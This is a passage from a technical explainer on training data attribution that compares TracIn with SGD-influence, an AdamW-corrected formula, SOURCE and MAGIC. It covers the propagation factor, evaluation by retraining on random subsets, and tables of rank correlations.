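Garima and colleagues consider this a weakness of the removal question, and one that affects near-copies as well as exact copies. They therefore prefer to explain how the loss changed between the start and end of training. Their choice makes sense for tracing where a prediction came from, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide which examples to delete and needs to know that deleting one copy will change nothing.

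The same disagreement affects the study of memorization. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that two groups independently defined memorization of an example as its influence on itself. Garima and colleagues measure that influence along the path, while Feldman and Zhang measure it by retraining on random subsets of the data. If every subset kept at least one of the two copies and training converged, retraining would show no memorization of either copy, but the path-based score would be as large as before.

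### Following a change through later training

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, developed a score that accounts for compensation later in training. They compare the original run with a second run that has the same starting weights and batches but leaves out one example. They call the difference between the two runs' weights SGD-influence.

Suppose training uses example i once, at step s, in a batch of b examples. The calculation then has three parts:

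1. Before step s, the two runs are identical. After it, their weights differ by (εₛ/b) ∇ℓ(wₛ, zᵢ), the part of the update that the second run left out.
2. At each later step t, both runs use the same batch, but at slightly different weights. To first order, their batch gradients differ by Hₜ times the difference in weights, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss. The step therefore multiplies the difference by I − εₜHₜ, where I is the identity matrix.
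3. At the end, the dot product of the remaining difference with the test point's loss gradient gives the estimated change in the test loss.

The result is

(εₛ/b) ∇ℓ(w_T, z) · (I − ε_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ε_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(wₛ, zᵢ).

If training used the example several times, Hara and colleagues add one such term for each use. A positive value means that removing the example would raise the test loss.

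The corresponding TracIn term is (εₛ/b) ∇ℓ(wₛ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₛ, zᵢ). It uses the test gradient at step s instead of at the end of training, and it lacks the product of matrices in the middle. This product, the propagation factor, carries an early change in the weights through the remaining steps.

In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, each later step multiplies the change by 1 − ελ. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the change is left if ελ is 0.1, and about 95% if ελ is 0.001. Later training therefore undoes changes in directions of high curvature and mostly preserves them where curvature is close to zero. Where the loss curves downwards, λ is negative and the change grows. TracIn counts all changes at their original size.

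In the earlier example, f(x) = wx trains for two steps with step size 0.5 on x = 1 with target 1. Omitting the first step raised the final loss by 0.094. TracIn gave that step a score of 0.5, while SGD-influence estimates 0.0625. Dropping the propagation factor from SGD-influence but keeping the test gradient at the end gives 0.125. SGD-influence predicts the change in the weight exactly, so its error comes only from the last part of the calculation, which approximates the squared error as linear in the weight.

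To compute these scores, Hara and colleagues save the weights at every step and go through the run backwards. They start with the test gradient at the final weights and multiply it by I − εH each time they move back a step. Software can compute the product of the Hessian H and a vector without writing out H. But saving the weights at every step takes as much storage here as it does for the exact path kernel.

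They checked the scores by retraining with each training example left out in turn. Each dataset had only 200 training examples, drawn from census records, newsgroup posts or MNIST images of 1 and 7. They repeated the experiment 100 times and compared the true and estimated orders of the examples using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For logistic regression, the average tau was between 0.93 and 0.95. For a neural network with two hidden layers of eight neurons, it was 0.75 on the census data and 0.45 on the other two datasets. Influence functions scored 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 on the same networks.

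A tau of 0.45 means the estimate puts about 72% of all pairs of examples in the right order. That is much better than chance, but the most influential examples are harder to identify. On the newsgroup posts, the 20 examples ranked most influential by the network's scores typically included only about eight of the 20 that actually were.

Hara and colleagues also used the scores to clean MNIST and CIFAR-10. Removing between 10 and 100 of the examples scored as most harmful significantly reduced the test error of convolutional networks. Going back through only the last of 20 epochs worked about as well as going back through all of them. This may be partly because they trained normally for 19 epochs and left out the harmful examples only in the last one.

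### Using the formula for the right optimizer

The propagation factor I − εH is correct for plain SGD, but most large models train with AdamW. Deng and colleagues measured how much this mismatch matters. As ground truth, they used the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which is the result of skipping one example at one step.

With AdamW, leaving out an example changes the weights and the running averages of the gradient and squared gradient, which affect later updates. Deng and colleagues' corrected formula tracks a change jointly through the weights and both averages, so it includes an example's indirect effect through the rescaling of the gradients. The path-kernel formula for Adam leaves out this indirect effect. The correction roughly triples the memory and computing time of the backward pass.

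The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects for models trained with AdamW, each at the lowest and the highest learning rate in the main comparison.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
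| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |

The AdamW version of SGD-influence does better than the original in every row, and roughly doubles the correlation for both language models at most learning rates. These figures don't include TracIn, but its usual formula also assumes plain gradient descent, so it has the same mismatch and also lacks the propagation factor.

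Both formulas do worse at higher learning rates because they are first-order approximations, and larger steps take the altered run further from the original one. The errors also accumulate, so the estimates are worst for examples used early in training. For examples used in the last few steps, the AdamW formula ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on MNIST.

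The best results come from fairly gentle training. The MNIST networks trained for one pass over about 5,000 images, or 78 steps. AdamW moves each weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.00001 no weight could move much more than 0.0008 during the run. The language models were already pretrained, and Llama 3.2-1B saw only 512 further examples. For each language model, Deng and colleagues computed the true effects of 50 training examples. We don't know from these tests how well the formula would work for a long training run from random weights.

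They also used the scores to choose training data during a run, by estimating how much each candidate example would help a certain number of steps later. On MNIST, the best number of steps was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error, and the error grows more slowly at lower learning rates. TracIn adds up immediate effects, which is equivalent to looking zero steps ahead. The smallest number they tried was 2, so this comparison doesn't show how much worse zero would have been.

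### Retraining on half the data

Random differences between training runs often hide the effect of removing a single example, so researchers usually remove many at once. This also partly answers Garima and colleagues' objection, because a large removal can take out several near-copies together.

If we delete the whole training set, the untrained model remains, and by completeness its loss exceeds the trained model's loss by exactly the sum of the idealized TracIn scores. The scores may not predict the effect of smaller removals. If the training set consists of 100 copies of one example, deleting 50 of them removes half of the total score but changes nothing after training to convergence.

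The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score. For a given test point, it works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for instance 100 subsets that each contain half the examples.
2. Train the model on each subset, preferably several times with different random choices, and average its output at the test point.
3. Predict the order of these outputs by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset.
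4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders, and average it over many test points.

In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues used this measure to compare TracIn with other methods, including their own, SOURCE. SOURCE approximates SGD-influence from a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments, usually three, and treats the average gradients and Hessian as constant within each one.

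The propagation factors then add up to a simple expression. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps at learning rate ε multiplies an example's average gradient by

(1 − e^(−εKσ)) / σ.

For 100 steps of size 0.1, a plain sum over steps would multiply the gradient by 10 in every direction. The expression multiplies it by 9.5 if σ is 0.01, but by only 1.0 if σ is 1. In flat directions the factor is close to εK, as in a plain sum, because later training undoes very little. In steep directions it is close to 1/σ, the weight that influence functions use. Influence functions are therefore approximately a special case of SOURCE with a single segment.

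In one test, Bae and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on about a tenth of FashionMNIST for 20 epochs. TracIn and SOURCE each used six checkpoints, and TracIn used the full, uncompressed gradients. The table gives the average correlations for subsets containing half the data. The last column averages each method's scores over ten training runs, except for TRAK, which combines runs in its own way.

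| Method | One training run | Ten training runs |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HyDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

TracIn's scores contain only a little information about retraining. Using ten runs hardly raises the correlation, so random variation between runs is not the main reason it is low. That variation mattered more for influence functions, whose correlation rose by half with ten runs.

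The version of HyDRA in this test is SGD-influence with every Hessian set to zero, which removes the propagation factor. It uses the weights from every training step but does no better than TracIn with six checkpoints. Influence functions use only the final weights but take curvature into account, and they do better than both. For this network, including curvature mattered more than following the training path closely.

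The ranking of the methods changed when Bae and colleagues trained networks for only three epochs, on data in which they had corrupted 30% of the labels or targets. TracIn did better than influence functions, which assume that training has converged, but SOURCE was still the most accurate. A short run also leaves fewer later steps to undo an early change, so TracIn should lose less accuracy by leaving out the propagation factor.

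Another test measured whether removing the training examples that each method ranked as most helpful for a correctly classified test image, and then retraining, made the network get the image wrong. Removing SOURCE's top-ranked examples changed more predictions than removing those of the other methods. This test is closer to how people use attribution than a test on random halves of the dataset, because people usually look at the top of the ranking.

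Bae and colleagues caution that success at predicting retraining may not carry over to other uses. TracIn has worked well for finding wrong labels and choosing fine-tuning data, even though its connection to the effect of removing training examples is unclear. Success at finding wrong labels also does not guarantee success at predicting retraining. TracIn did well on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, but its correlation here was only 0.20.

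### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) show in *MAGIC* that, despite the low correlations in these tests, it is possible to predict the effect of removing a small amount of training data without retraining the network. They give every training example a weight of 1 in the loss, then differentiate through every step of training to compute the derivative of the final test loss with respect to each of these weights. To predict the effect of removing some examples, they change those examples' weights from 1 to 0 and assume that the test loss changes linearly with the weights.

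For plain SGD, MAGIC computes the same derivative as SGD-influence, so it includes the propagation factor. MAGIC also differentiates through Adam's running averages and does not approximate the Hessian. It saves memory by recomputing parts of the run instead of keeping the weights from every step, so the number of saved states grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data and retrained with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. For a ResNet-9 network on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between MAGIC's predicted test losses and the actual ones was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes. The other methods' predictions were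 so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same plot.

We can't compare these correlations directly with SOURCE's 0.46. Bae and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over random choices, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% and held the random choices fixed. MAGIC's accuracy falls as the share of removed data rises to 20%, because the straight-line assumption becomes less accurate. Fixing the random choices also removes variation that no method could predict from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and influence functions, which are designed to predict the average over many runs, but not with TracIn.

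TracIn and MAGIC both describe one particular training run. MAGIC's results show that such a run contains enough information to predict the effects of removing small amounts of training data almost perfectly. TracIn leaves out much of this information because it omits the propagation factor.

MAGIC is accurate but slow when there are many test points, because each one needs its own backward pass through all of training. A pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image it takes about 15 minutes on a single A100 processor, so all 10,000 test images would take more than 100 days. TracIn can compute the gradients of the training examples once and reuse them for every test point.

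The method also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the example weights have smooth effects, and many standard procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it is often enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out what the model learned from the data in those first steps, when the tangent kernel tends to change fastest.
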